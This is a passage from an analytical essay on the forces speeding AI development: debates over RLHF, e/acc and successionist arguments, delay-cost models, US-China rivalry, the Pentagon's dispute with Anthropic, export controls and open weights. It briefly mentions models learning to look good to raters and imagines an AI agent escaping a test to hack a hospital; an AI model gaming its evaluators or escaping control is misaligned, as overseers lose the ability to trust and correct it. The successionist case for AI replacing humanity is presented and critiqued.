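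Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, disagreed in the comments. He thought RLHF was almost the only substantial difference between GPT-3 and ChatGPT, and that ChatGPT had added roughly $10 billion to investment in AI. Christiano replied that ChatGPT succeeded because it was easy to use and because the public hadn't noticed how much the models had improved. He thought training ChatGPT to imitate good conversations would have worked nearly as well, and he expected that the team behind it would have done something equivalent without him. Habryka answered that the team's leader was also motivated by safety, so this didn't show that people who weren't worried about AI would have done the same work.

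Their disagreement narrowed when they put numbers on it, though all the numbers were informed guesses. Habryka put total investment in AI at $200 billion to $500 billion a year, so $10 billion was an increase of 2% to 5%, which Christiano found reasonable. Christiano then estimated that releasing ChatGPT had brought AGI forward by one to four weeks. Habryka estimated eight to 16 weeks, because he thought the new money was aimed more directly at AGI than most investment and might have intensified the race. He attributed at least half of ChatGPT's effect to RLHF, so RLHF would account for at least four to eight weeks.

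A few weeks later Habryka found what he considered new evidence in Sydney, a Microsoft chatbot that had threatened and insulted its users. If Microsoft had trained Sydney without RLHF, as one commentator guessed, then the alternatives to RLHF were much worse than Christiano had thought. But this was only a guess, and a company in Microsoft's position would have had a strong reason to develop something better.

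Some critics also argue that RLHF hides problems by teaching a model to look good to the people rating it. Christiano agrees that this can happen but thinks it also gives researchers realistic examples to study. He thinks the better argument against people like him is that they helped train language models at all. A person can avoid training them even if they think somebody will eventually invent RLHF.

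### Torres's charge

In the Salon article, Torres takes that argument much further, claiming that the people who warned most loudly about AGI also did the most to speed up its development. Tallinn funded the companies he feared, and Altman, Amodei, Legg and Musk founded them. Yudkowsky, who now wants governments to shut down the largest AI data centres, made the idea of AGI popular among the people who went on to build it. Altman has written that Yudkowsky helped DeepMind get funding and was "critical in the decision to start OpenAI". Altman was partly teasing him, but Torres thinks the claim is right, and suggests that without the doomers there would probably be no race today. Torres also accuses them of creating the danger and then asking to be put in charge.

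The usual reply is that others would have built AI anyway, and there is good evidence that they would have continued the research. Karpathy noted in 2018 that Google had submitted 83 papers to a leading AI conference, while the top universities had submitted 20 to 30 each. In 2017 Sutskever estimated that Google Brain, a laboratory separate from DeepMind, had about 100,000 chips for training AI. Neither Google's money nor the basic methods of AI came from people who feared extinction.

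But Google also could have built much larger language models, and at first chose not to do so aggressively. Christiano mentions this decision as one of several things that affected the pace of AI, and OpenAI's success made it much harder for Google to keep holding back. So somebody would probably have built these systems eventually, but the reply doesn't show that they would have done so as soon. Altman's 2015 email has the same gap, because he asked whether anyone could stop humanity from developing AI, not whether anyone could delay it.

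Another reply is that if everyone who feared AI had stayed away from it, the people who remained would have been less careful. This may be true, and it is why the entry condition includes R and r. But it helps the founders' case only if their greater care has outweighed the acceleration. Torres would say it plainly hasn't, though nobody can check what would have happened without them.

Torres's charge also covers people who did very different things. Yudkowsky wrote essays and organised a conference, and he could hardly have known in 2010 that one of his speakers would find funding there for a company that Google would later buy. Tallinn's investment in Anthropic is harder to excuse this way. By 2021 he had seen OpenAI start as a safer alternative to Google and become another competitor, so he had good reason to expect that a safer alternative to OpenAI might do the same.

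## People who want AI faster, or want it to replace us

Many founders of the leading AI companies thought they were building something dangerous and needed a reason to do it anyway. Other people have never felt they needed such a reason. Some think AI will do so much good that any delay is harmful. A smaller group, the successionists, think it would be acceptable or even good for AI to replace humanity. These beliefs are easy to confuse because one movement includes people who hold each, but many people who want AI quickly want it to benefit humans.

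### Effective accelerationism

Effective accelerationism, or e/acc, is a movement that began in May 2022 with a newsletter by four people using pseudonyms. Its name is a play on effective altruism, many of whose followers want AI companies to be cautious. *Forbes* later revealed that one of the four, "Beff Jezos", was Guillaume Verdon, a Canadian physicist who had worked on quantum computing at Google. The well-known investors Marc Andreessen and Garry Tan added "e/acc" to their social media profiles.

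In *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*, beff bases the founders' reasoning on physics. The physicist Jeremy England has proposed that matter with a steady supply of energy tends to rearrange itself so that it absorbs and uses up more of that energy. From this, beff concludes that the universe favours whatever captures the most usable energy. Living things capture energy, and intelligent ones do it better because they can find new sources. Companies and states do it too, and markets direct resources to the most useful of them, so beff regards capitalism as a form of intelligence. beff argues that people should help this process along, and calls this following the "will of the universe".

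A second argument is about regulation. The biologist Ronald Fisher showed that a population's average fitness rises faster when its members differ more in fitness. By analogy, a civilisation that tries many things at once should adapt faster than one that follows a plan. Regulators also have incomplete information and simple theories, so beff thinks they can't steer something as complicated as an economy.

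The argument about regulation is the better of the two, because markets use information that no planner has. But selection works by letting failures die while successes multiply. This is fine for restaurants, because a city has many of them, but if an experiment kills all of humanity, nobody is left to learn from it.

The argument from physics is weaker. Even if it correctly describes what tends to happen, that doesn't mean we should want it to. One reader of the notes imagined a doctor who declines to treat a woman's cancer because her death would return her nutrients to the universe. And if the universe already tends toward more intelligence as strongly as beff thinks, it isn't clear why we would need to help.

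Andreessen's *Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, published in October 2023, shares the movement's faith in markets but argues more from concern for human life. It claims that any slowing of AI will lead to deaths, and that deaths AI could have prevented are "a form of murder", according to 404 Media's *Marc Andreesen manifesto says AI regulation is a form of murder*. Fortune (2023) asked whether anyone was seriously calling for slower AI in medicine, and what Andreessen had to say about the people AI might kill.

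"Murder" is the wrong word, because a legislator who delays a model to make it safer isn't trying to kill patients. If blocking an AI that would have saved people counts as murder, releasing one that kills people would seem to count too. But the argument against delay doesn't depend on the word. If AI would have cured someone who died during a delay, that person died because of the delay, whatever the legislator intended.

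### What a year's delay costs

About 60 million people die each year, out of a world population of some 8.2 billion. Suppose AI would have prevented a share f of those deaths. If we count only people now alive, and count each life equally, a year's delay costs f × 60 million lives. If the delay lowers the chance of extinction by d, it saves d × 8.2 billion lives on average. It is therefore worth its cost if

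d > f × 60 million / 8.2 billion ≈ 0.73% × f

If AI would have prevented every death during a year's delay, the delay has to lower the chance of extinction by more than 0.73 percentage points to save lives on balance. The threshold falls to about 0.07 points if AI would have prevented a tenth of those deaths.

This is a serious argument for speed if the risk is small. Even if AI would have prevented every death during a one-year delay, the delay could be justified if the extra safety work removed enough of the extinction risk. Someone who puts that risk at 1% would have to believe the work could remove most of it, while someone who puts it at 20% would only have to believe the work could remove about 4% of that 20% risk.

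The value of f is very uncertain. AI would prevent few deaths at first, because new treatments have to go through trials and then reach billions of people. A delay could still lead to many deaths, because it would also postpone the later years, when the treatments are in wide use. A better reason for a low f is that governments could slow the most dangerous general models without slowing the narrower tools that medical researchers use. We should also lower f to allow for the chance that AI goes wrong, because it would prevent no deaths if it killed everyone.

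Counting years of life instead of lives can change the threshold a lot. Most people who die in a given year are old. If AI cured their diseases but not ageing, and each of them lived another 12 years, they would gain less than the roughly 40 years that extinction would take from the average living person. The threshold would then fall to 0.73 × 12/40 ≈ 0.22 points, again multiplied by f. But if AI could reverse ageing, an 80-year-old who died just before it arrived would lose as many centuries as a child would, and the threshold would return to about 0.73 points.

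Counting future generations equally with people alive today has a much bigger effect. If 100 times as many people as are alive now would live in the future, the threshold would be only about 0.007 points, so almost any real improvement in safety would justify a year's delay. Not everyone accepts this way of counting, because people who never exist can't miss the lives they would have had.

### Bostrom and Jones on taking the risk

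Nick Bostrom did much to make people afraid of superintelligence, so his 2026 paper surprised some of his readers. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) compares developing superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise kill the patient. Bostrom considers only the interests of people who already exist. By his figures, 170,000 people die every day without superintelligence.

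He first supposes that people have 40 years left on average and that a successful superintelligence would give them 1,400, which is how long we would live on average if we always faced the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old. If x is the chance that the superintelligence kills everyone at once, building it raises life expectancy when (1 − x) × 1,400 > 40, which is true for any risk below about 97%. If success would add only 20 years, the risk would have to be below about 33%.

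Those limits come from comparing building superintelligence now with never building it. Bostrom then considers waiting while safety research lowers the risk. The table gives the waiting time that maximises the average person's remaining years of life.

| Yearly fall in the risk | Risk now: 5% | Risk now: 20% | Risk now: 50% | Risk now: 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | No wait | No wait | No wait | No wait |
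| 10% | No wait | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

The longest waits are justified when the risk is high and safety research makes steady but slow progress. There is no point in waiting for research that achieves nothing, and a short wait is enough if it works very fast.

One assumption biases these results towards haste. Bostrom converts 40 remaining years of life into a constant 2.5% chance of dying each year, but only about 0.73% of people die each year, because most people are young and their deaths are decades away. With that rate in his formula, and a 20% risk that falls by a tenth each year, the best wait grows from eight months to nearly 12 years. That is too long, because people now alive will die at a higher rate as they age. The right answer within his model is probably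 somewhat less than 12 years, but much more than eight months.

Bostrom adds other considerations one at a time. Many people wouldn't risk their lives on a coin toss to double the years they have left, and allowing for this makes waiting more attractive. Caring less about the distant future does too, unless life after superintelligence would be much better than life now. Giving extra weight to the worst off makes waiting less attractive, because people who are old, sick or poor have less to lose and less time to wait.

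Bostrom's most practical suggestion is to move quickly until a superintelligent system is nearly ready, then pause for months or a few years before deploying it widely. Safety researchers would learn most at that stage, since they could study the system itself. The plan assumes that developers can hold a dangerous system safely while they study it, but some of the security incidents of 2026 began during tests. It also requires someone to stop when they have the most to lose by stopping. Bostrom likes the idea of a leading developer using up its lead on extra precautions, but he admits that any lead is now only a few months.

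He also lists many ways a pause could go wrong. Work might move to less careful countries or into the military, or a temporary ban might become permanent. He says his analysis doesn't by itself support any particular policy.

Häggström's *Full speed ahead* nevertheless treats the paper as an argument for accelerationism, which he finds abhorrent in present circumstances. Another critic, commenting on *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, predicted that people would remember the surgery metaphor and forget the caveats. Bostrom replied that considering only existing people was not the view he would endorse all things considered, but might be part of a better one. It is reasonable to explore a partial view in philosophy, but the critic is probably right that people will quote the metaphor without the caveats.

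In *The AI Dilemma*, the economist Charles Jones (2024) asks a similar question about wealth by imagining a society deciding how long to use an AI that speeds up economic growth but might kill everyone. The Digital Speaker's *AI* gives his best-known example, in which AI makes the economy grow by 10% a year and carries a 1% risk of catastrophe each year. Society might use it for 40 years, becoming about 50 times richer and accepting a one-in-three chance of disaster.

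The following calculation reproduces this result. Suppose another year of AI raises everyone's consumption by 10% from then on, but carries a 1% chance of killing everyone. The gain is worth the risk as long as people value a year of life at less than 10% ÷ 1% = 10 times their annual consumption. Suppose they value it at six times at the start. As they get richer, extra consumption matters less to them and staying alive matters more. If each 1% rise in consumption always adds the same amount to their wellbeing, the multiple rises by 0.1 a year and reaches 10 after 40 years. By then, consumption has grown about 55-fold and the accumulated risk is 33%.

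Small changes to these assumptions can change the result a lot. If the yearly risk were 2%, the limit would be five times a year's consumption, and society shouldn't use the AI at all. If the risk stayed at 1% but the benefit of extra income shrank faster as income rose (relative risk aversion of 2 instead of 1), society should stop using the AI after about four and a half years, when income would be 57% higher and the accumulated risk would be about 4%.

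Bostrom notes that the society Jones models would accept much more risk if AI also lowered death rates. People who are already comfortable have little reason to risk their lives for more money, but they may do so for a much longer life. The case for haste is therefore much stronger if AI will cure ageing than if it will only make us rich. Jones has also argued that even selfish people should want more spending on AI safety.

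These models calculate the best choice for a whole society, which may differ from a developer's own best choice. Binder (2021), in *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, finds that accepting a risk of a few percent could be rational for humanity, and that selfish people who want to survive should accept even more. He concludes that better safety techniques won't always reduce the danger, because they may persuade such people to go ahead sooner.

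### Arguments for replacing humanity

Successionists give different arguments. Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, argues mainly that succession is inevitable. He reasons that nobody governs the whole world, so nobody can make everyone stop developing AI. In his view, researchers will eventually understand intelligence and won't stop at the human level, and the most intelligent beings will then tend to gain resources and power. Sutton thinks we can choose to regard these beings as our offspring and be proud of them. Like parents, he says, we can guide and teach them but eventually have to let them go.

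Jürgen Schmidhuber, a German computer scientist who helped develop an influential kind of neural network, sees humanity as one stage in the universe's progress towards greater complexity. He expects AIs to be curious, like scientists, and to leave for space, where most of the energy and materials are. He thinks they will have little reason to fight us, and finds it beautiful to take part in something larger than our species.

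Daniel Faggella, who runs an AI research and media company, wants AI to be a "worthy successor" to humanity, so capable and morally valuable that we would prefer it to decide the future of life. He thinks such a successor would be conscious and keep creating new kinds of value. He also favours international governance of AGI, because he doubts that a race between companies will produce such a successor. People who want AI to replace us may therefore also want it to arrive more slowly.

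According to its notes, e/acc has no particular allegiance to biological life, and beff expects intelligence to need other kinds of bodies to reach the stars. But a commenter on *Based Beff Jezos and the Accelerationists* disputes the charge that Verdon would accept an AI that killed everyone. The commenter says Verdon thinks this outcome is unlikely because a world with less consciousness would be worth less, and adds that people who trust markets expect them to make AI beneficial. This view is much kinder than wanting humanity dead, but it relies heavily on markets to make AI beneficial.

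Even if all of Sutton's premises are true, his argument shows only which beings are likely to win, not that it would be good for them to win. A weed that takes over a garden is fitter than the flowers in the same sense. In a discussion of *Alignment and succession*, a reader who defends a mild form of successionism accepts part of this objection, writing that if our mathematics implies that a uniform cloud of gas has the most value, we should distrust the mathematics. The reader also compares succession to replacing a poor forest with a better one, but people, unlike trees, have opinions about being replaced.

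Another objection is that our successors may not be conscious. If they aren't, they could fill the galaxy with activity that nobody enjoys. The e/acc notes dismiss this worry on the grounds that conscious intelligence would outcompete the unconscious kind, but they give no evidence. Computers already beat us at chess, and hardly anyone thinks they have to be conscious to do it. Faggella insists that our successors be conscious, which answers the objection in principle, but nobody has a reliable test for consciousness, and a mistake might be impossible to undo.

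Successionists, who want AI to replace humanity, haven't asked the rest of us whether we agree. They sometimes reply that past generations never agreed to be replaced by us, and that defending humanity against a better species is a kind of prejudice. But past generations had children and died naturally, usually hoping their children would outlive them. Handing the world to AI could mean killing people or taking away their power while they are alive. We can also believe AIs deserve moral consideration without thinking they deserve everything we have.

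### Why the idea spreads

*The Memetics of AI Successionism*, by the AI safety researcher Kulveit, tries to explain the appeal of successionism instead of refuting it. Most people who build advanced AI know why others think it is dangerous, but they also want to think of themselves as good. Kulveit argues that this tension is painful and draws people to ideas that relieve it. Successionism relieves it very well because it presents a possible catastrophe as a noble achievement and the people who build AI as its heroes.

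Kulveit thinks people assemble the idea that AI should replace us from familiar parts. They hear that humans are cruel and irrational, that AIs are our children, that it is bigotry to favour our own species, and that nobody can stop progress anyway. Each is easier to accept because people have heard something like it before. He also mentions more common ways to relieve the same tension, such as believing that it is better for the good guys to build AGI first.

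Several readers of *The Memetics of AI Successionism* thought its explanation was too convenient. One pointed out that we could explain fear of AI in a similar way, since it is exciting to think you know a terrible secret. Kulveit replied that successionism needs a special explanation because it doesn't help people predict or do anything useful, and almost no philosophers endorse it. The first reason is weak, because plenty of sincere moral beliefs don't help us predict anything. His account is plausible for someone who became a successionist after joining an AI company, but less plausible for the roboticist Hans Moravec, who called future machines our "mind children" in the 1980s, when AI researchers had much less to feel guilty about.

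### Whether these beliefs change what happens

The e/acc movement doesn't seem to control much money. Verdon's company Extropic, which is designing a new kind of AI chip, had raised $14.1 million, according to Turing Church's *Effective accelerationism (e/acc) is good*. Anthropic's share sales in November 2026 came to more than 7,000 times as much, and probably few of the buyers were motivated by e/acc's beliefs about the thermodynamic destiny of the universe.

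Andreessen has much more influence. Axios' *Civilization depends on more AI, Marc Andreessen says* (2023) reported that Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, listened to him and had invited him to a forum on AI. But Andreessen was already a famous investor and probably didn't need a manifesto to get the invitation. His firm invests in AI companies, so he would have had good reason to oppose strict rules, and to spend money opposing them, even if he had never thought about the harm from delaying AI.

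This doesn't show that he is insincere. But someone whose main concern was preventing deaths would want to know how many AI might cause, and would support a delay if it prevented more deaths than it caused. The manifesto doesn't estimate how many people AI might kill. Its argument about lives looks more like a justification for a policy Andreessen already had other reasons to want.

It is even harder to find a decision that depended on successionism. Sutton and Schmidhuber helped develop methods that others now use, but both had ordinary scientific reasons for doing so. Larry Page, whom Musk accused of being content for AI to replace us, had more power than either. But Google was slow to release large language models while Page was one of its controlling shareholders. If Musk's story is true, the biggest effect of Page's view was that it frightened Musk into helping to found OpenAI.

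These beliefs may matter more inside companies, where they can make people less reluctant to do what their employer already wants. An engineer who thinks humanity's replacement would be a triumph is less likely to object to a risky launch or resign over it. The belief that delay lets people die probably affects many more decisions, because people who fear AI can hold it too. Amodei has written at length about the diseases AI might cure. A developer who takes both the danger and the cures seriously has to weigh each month of caution against the patients who might die during it, so a short pause is easier to justify than a long one.

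## Governments and national rivalry

Some officials object to even a short pause because they fear a rival state would use the time to catch up or take the lead. The United States and China have most of the world's computing power for AI, and each speeds up partly because of what it expects the other to do.

### The security dilemma

In 1950 the political scientist John Herz described how countries that only want to be safe can make each other less safe. He called this the security dilemma. It develops in steps:

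1. A country isn't sure what its rival intends, so it takes a precaution, such as building AI for its armed forces.
2. The rival can see what the country is building but not why, and has to allow for the chance that it is preparing to attack.
3. The rival builds more too, also as a precaution.
4. The first country takes this as evidence that it was right to be afraid, and builds more.

In a security dilemma, two countries can race to develop AI even if neither wants superiority, because each fears the other's intentions. Convincing reassurance could in principle stop such a race. It would not stop one driven by a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side would hurry even if it were certain that the other would be careful.

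Robert Jervis, another political scientist, argued in 1978 that the dilemma is worst when attacking is easier than defending and when nobody can tell defensive weapons from offensive ones. AI makes this distinction very hard to draw. A country can use a model that finds software flaws to protect its own power stations or to shut down another country's, and a foreign observer can't tell from a test score which use it intends.

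Governments also find it difficult to reassure their rivals. In December 2026 Elbridge Colby, the Pentagon's head of policy, said that the United States was "not pursuing the strangulation of China" but that it insisted on "a favorable balance of power" in the Indo-Pacific, according to The Korea Times' *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says* (2026). A balance that favours the United States is bound to look worse to officials in Beijing than to Colby, who may regard it as purely defensive. Those officials also have to plan for his successors.

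### What governments do to speed AI up

Governments can increase the supply of almost everything a frontier model needs, and can also affect how much developers hurry:

- They pay for research, computing power and chip factories, or give tax breaks to companies that build them.
- They provide land and electricity, and approve data centres faster.
- They buy AI for their armed forces, which gives developers revenue and a reason to build what soldiers want.
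- They block or repeal rules that would make developers wait.
- They tell the public that the country is in a race, which can make caution sound disloyal and leads rivals to expect haste.

The Trump administration has promoted both faster AI development and some safeguards. In July 2025 the White House published *America's AI Action Plan*, subtitled *Winning the Race*, with more than 90 proposed measures. Officials planned to open federal land to data centres, shorten environmental reviews and consider a state's AI rules when deciding where to send federal money. They also proposed research on how to understand and control AI, tests of frontier models for national-security risks, and more screening of orders for synthetic DNA. These measures could bring safeguards forward.

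Trump launched the Genesis Mission by executive order that November, comparing its urgency to that of the Manhattan Project. The Department of Energy is to use its supercomputers and the government's scientific data to train AI models and agents that help with research. Much of this work is specialised science, such as research on fusion and new materials, which many people who want to slow general AI would welcome. But the mission also gives AI companies a large public partner, and methods for automating physics experiments might help to automate AI research.

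Trump himself has been blunter about the race. The Los Angeles Times' *A divided Trump team closes ranks ahead of AI talks with China* (2026) reported that he told the United Nations in September 2026 that "whoever wins superintelligence, wins". After meeting Chinese leader Xi Jinping in Washington that month, he said that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes". CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* also quotes his estimate that the country led China by at least a year and perhaps two.

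If Trump is right about the lead, every American developer could pause for six weeks, as Anthropic did with early training of its next model, and the country would still be more than ten months ahead. He treats the lead as something to protect, but developers could also use that time to work on safety. Still, he has said that "we have to be careful" with the technology, and in September he signed a voluntary accord with AI companies on internal controls and outside audits.

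### The case for staying ahead

The US government has a serious argument for wanting a lead in AI. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who handles much of the relationship with China, says that keeping American AI labs ahead is the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models that people are using in cyberattacks (The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). A country that fell far behind might be unable to protect its networks or deter an attack.

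An authoritarian government could also use AI to watch its whole population and make itself much harder to remove. Nolan reports that Anthropic warned investors about high-tech surveillance states and said it would work with free societies to counteract them. If the United States alone stopped building the most dangerous AI systems, its officials would also have less influence over how others built them.

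A repressive government harms the people it rules even if, as a critic might point out, it has no plans to attack anyone abroad, and other countries can't be sure it will remain peaceful. A better objection is that winning doesn't protect a country from losing control of its own AI. A large lead is valuable if the main danger is what a rival would do with AI that works, but if the main danger is AI that nobody can control, a lead helps only if the leader uses it to be careful.

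### What China is pursuing

American officials often talk as if China were racing towards the same kind of general AI as American companies, but Chinese policy documents only partly support this. In 2017 China's State Council, its cabinet, set a goal of making the country the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030. But its "AI Plus" plan of August 2025 was mostly about putting AI to use in industry, science, consumer goods and public services. The State Council wanted more than 70% adoption of AI agents and smart devices by 2027 and more than 90% by 2030.

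Chinese officials give a similar account abroad. The Los Angeles Times reports that China claims to want specialised AI throughout its industries, not an all-powerful superintelligence, and presents America's largely unregulated companies as the existential threat. Sheila Jasanoff, who studies science and technology policy at Harvard, told the newspaper that China "has a much clearer vision of what it is seeking to accomplish".

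Other evidence points towards a race. The founder of the Chinese company DeepSeek has said its goal is AGI, and in 2025 Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, described superintelligence as the ultimate goal. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, says China is close enough to believe it can catch up (VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*). Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, a think tank, says China's armed forces also want AI that lets them act faster than an enemy (VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*). But an army can pursue that without building AGI.

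These views are compatible if the state mainly wants to spread AI through the economy while some of its companies pursue AGI. Outsiders can't easily check how much the state is helping those companies. A country that is behind has a reason to deny that it is racing, and American companies have a reason to insist that it is racing if they want fewer rules.

Chinese officials' private statements are also ambiguous. When American and Chinese delegations met in Switzerland in 2024, the Chinese side treated American worries about runaway AI as almost theoretical, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026). Officials who think superintelligence is theoretical have little reason to race towards it, but also little reason to be careful if one of their companies gets close.

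Whether China works independently or copies American methods affects the American argument for speed. Suppose the United States is on course to build a dangerous capability in January 2029 and China in January 2030, but the United States hurries and finishes in July 2028. If China works independently, its date stays the same and the American lead grows from 12 months to 18. If China copies American methods, it also finishes six months earlier, in July 2029. The lead is then still 12 months, and everyone has six months less to prepare.

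The truth is probably somewhere in between, because a country can copy a method and still lack the chips to use it. But TAG24's *Beijing urges US to work with China to promote AI governance* reported in May 2026 that the White House has accused Chinese entities of "industrial-scale" efforts to steal American technology. If the accusation is accurate, it gives American companies good reason to improve their security, but it weakens the case for making them hurry.

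If China is mainly trying to spread AI through its economy, racing to build the most powerful model may be the wrong response. A country that uses adequate models in every factory and hospital could gain more than a country with a better model that few businesses know how to use. The United States could compete by helping its businesses adopt AI, which doesn't require building a more dangerous system.

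### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

Governments that see AI as a source of military power also want to control how they use it. The Pentagon had a contract with Anthropic worth about $200 million and wanted permission to use Claude for any lawful purpose. Anthropic refused because it did not want its models used for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. In February 2026, Trump said he had told all federal agencies to stop using the company's technology.

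In March the government designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk under two laws. This allowed officials to stop contractors from using Anthropic's products in government work, according to *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer.

The Pentagon's position was that it, not the company, should set the terms on which it used AI. In court, the government argued that Claude was "subject to manipulation" by Anthropic and cited tasks the model had refused. The underlying concern is reasonable, because an army can't easily rely on a tool if the supplier may decide during a war which lawful orders the tool will carry out, and in a democracy elected governments normally make such decisions.

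Anthropic says the government punished it for insisting on limits in a contract and for speaking about them in public. It denied being a security risk and pointed out that nobody had found it acted maliciously. Its lawyers argue that the decision exposes American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands (Varona, 2026, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). The Pentagon could have bought a different model without also restricting what its contractors used.

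The courts have ruled differently on the two designations. In August a federal court in California struck down one as unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's public statements. In September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one, finding that it resulted from failed contract negotiations, not from anything Anthropic had said.

By then the government had dropped its claim that Anthropic could manipulate the military version of Claude after delivery. The judges found it was enough that the company had trained the model and could in theory send updates. As the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer points out, this reasoning could apply to many ordinary suppliers.

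Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and in November the government urged it not to. Morse (2026) thinks a rehearing is likely because the court has reversed panels that sided with the executive in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*).

Supporters of the Pentagon and of Anthropic both appeal to national security. A think tank aligned with Trump cited Anthropic's own warnings about AI in support of the Pentagon, while former security officials, including ex-CIA director Leon Panetta, argued that Anthropic's position strengthens America's lead (Foretek (2026), in *Catholic Scholars, Ex-Nat'l Security Officials Back Anthropic*).

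The lost contract was worth little more than 1% of Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026, so it can't have slowed the company much. The effect on other developers may matter more. OpenAI quickly reached its own agreement with the Pentagon, reportedly without the constraints that Anthropic had wanted, and any developer now knows that it can lose more than one contract by insisting on limits. But the Pentagon was willing to give up some capability to keep control when it removed one of the best available models from the armed forces, so speed was hardly the government's only concern.

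### Export controls

The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since 2022. It tightened the rules on 16 November 2026 because Chinese companies had been renting computing power in Southeast Asian data centres that contained chips they could not buy. Overseas data centres serving customers in China, Russia, Iran or Cuba must now identify who will use the chips. Sellers need additional licences for sales to Malaysia, Singapore and three other countries where the US government sees a high risk that chips will be diverted.

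Bessent had wanted tougher limits, while Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had wanted looser ones. Trump described the choice as between not insulting China and getting "down and dirty", and said neither view was right or wrong.

The controls probably slow China down. Daniel Remler of the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, calls them "the key obstacle to China's AI progress". But they also give Chinese companies a reason to buy from Chinese chipmakers, which can use the money to improve.

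Bessent's remarks support both views. He said that China had ordered few of Nvidia's H200 chips, the most advanced it can buy under licence, because it was trying to build its own, but that it was "probably many years behind". In the same week Nvidia said it had stopped shipping that family of chips to China, according to Infobae's *Donald Trump y Xi Jinping acordaron mantener el control humano* (2026). If Chinese buyers don't want the best chip they are allowed to have, American officials have less influence over those buyers than they once did.

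Whether the controls work may depend on when dangerous AI arrives. Suppose, using invented numbers, that China would import 100 units of computing power a year without controls and 20 with them. It makes 20 units a year itself at the start. That production grows by 30% a year without controls and by 80% with them, because every Chinese developer then needs local chips. After four years, China would be adding about 230 units a year with the controls and about 157 without them.

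| Year | New computing power without controls | New computing power with controls |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 126 | 56 |
| 2 | 134 | 85 |
| 3 | 144 | 137 |
| 4 | 157 | 230 |
| 5 | 174 | 398 |

The controls reduce China's supply of computing power for three years and increase it from the fourth. By the end of the fifth year, China has added more computing power in total than it would have without them. Someone who expects dangerous AI within three years should therefore favor these controls much more than someone who expects it in ten. The controls would still be reducing China's supply in the fifth year if Chinese chip production grew by only 40% a year under them.

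Controls also worsen the security dilemma. American officials see them as a way to keep dangerous technology from a rival, while Beijing called the November rule "economic coercion" (WPXI's *China pushes back after US warns of growing risks for American firms*). The controls might still be worth having, because a rival with fewer chips is less able to build a dangerous system, even if it resents them. But they make it harder to persuade China that a proposal to slow AI is really about safety.

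### Talks between Washington and Beijing

The 2024 meeting between American and Chinese officials in Switzerland failed because the Chinese delegation quickly turned the conversation to export controls. Jake Sullivan, then the American national security adviser, later said that Chinese officials naturally see any American proposal to limit a capability as "a trap". Even so, in November 2024 both governments agreed that humans should control decisions to use nuclear weapons.

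The Trump administration showed little interest in continuing the talks until the spring of 2026, when Anthropic's Mythos model alarmed officials in both countries. Trump and Xi agreed in May to begin a dialogue on AI, and in September they announced that it would cover risks and benefits, with another exchange due by November. They also agreed to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other.

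The White House said Trump and Xi had agreed to use Trump's preferred term, "super intelligence". ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the White House calling the talks the "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", but China's State Council calling them the "AI Dialogue". The two governments also seemed to want different things from the talks. Before the September summit, Trump wrote that he wanted to leave superintelligence "exactly where it is", while Xi called for development to remain under human control (Hindustan Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents*). China also wants global rules to be set mainly at the United Nations, whereas Trump opposes "any form of globalist regulation".

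A channel for reporting AI incidents to each other could be useful to the United States and China even if they never agree on rules. If an American AI agent escaped during a test and broke into a Chinese hospital's computers, a quick explanation might stop Chinese officials from treating it as an attack. But a government can only report incidents it knows about. Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, told VOA that both countries would first need to make their own companies report serious incidents, then agree on which ones to share.

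The main result officials had described by early December came from a November meeting in Shenzhen. Bessent said Trump and Xi had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions that use AI, and that AI must not carry out major military actions by itself. According to VOA, no written statement from the talks mentioned the agreement. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* adds that neither government has explained how it would work or how anyone would check compliance. The agreement also leaves both countries free to build more capable AI as fast as they like. Bessent said it had "nothing to do with competition".

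The American and Chinese armed forces have more experience with limited agreements of this kind. Their officers met in Shanghai in November to discuss how to prevent unsafe encounters, and they are negotiating a memorandum on accident prevention. The Korea Times reports that progress has been slow, partly because American officials disagree among themselves. An AI agreement would be harder to check, because an officer can see a ship coming too close but not whether a person or a program gave the order.

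## Developers who release model weights

Meta, DeepSeek, Xiaomi and the French company Mistral have all published the weights of some of their models. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and they determine how it responds. Anyone with suitable computers can download an open-weight model, run it and alter it. Closed models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, stay on computers their developers control. Export controls can make chips hard to buy, but they don't stop anyone from using a model whose weights are already online.

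### What a developer gives up

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models for the British government. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* explains that a developer who publishes weights permanently loses the ability to monitor users, ban them, repair a safeguard in every copy or withdraw the model. A company that finds a dangerous flaw in a closed model a month after release can switch the model off, but if the weights are public, people will already have copies.

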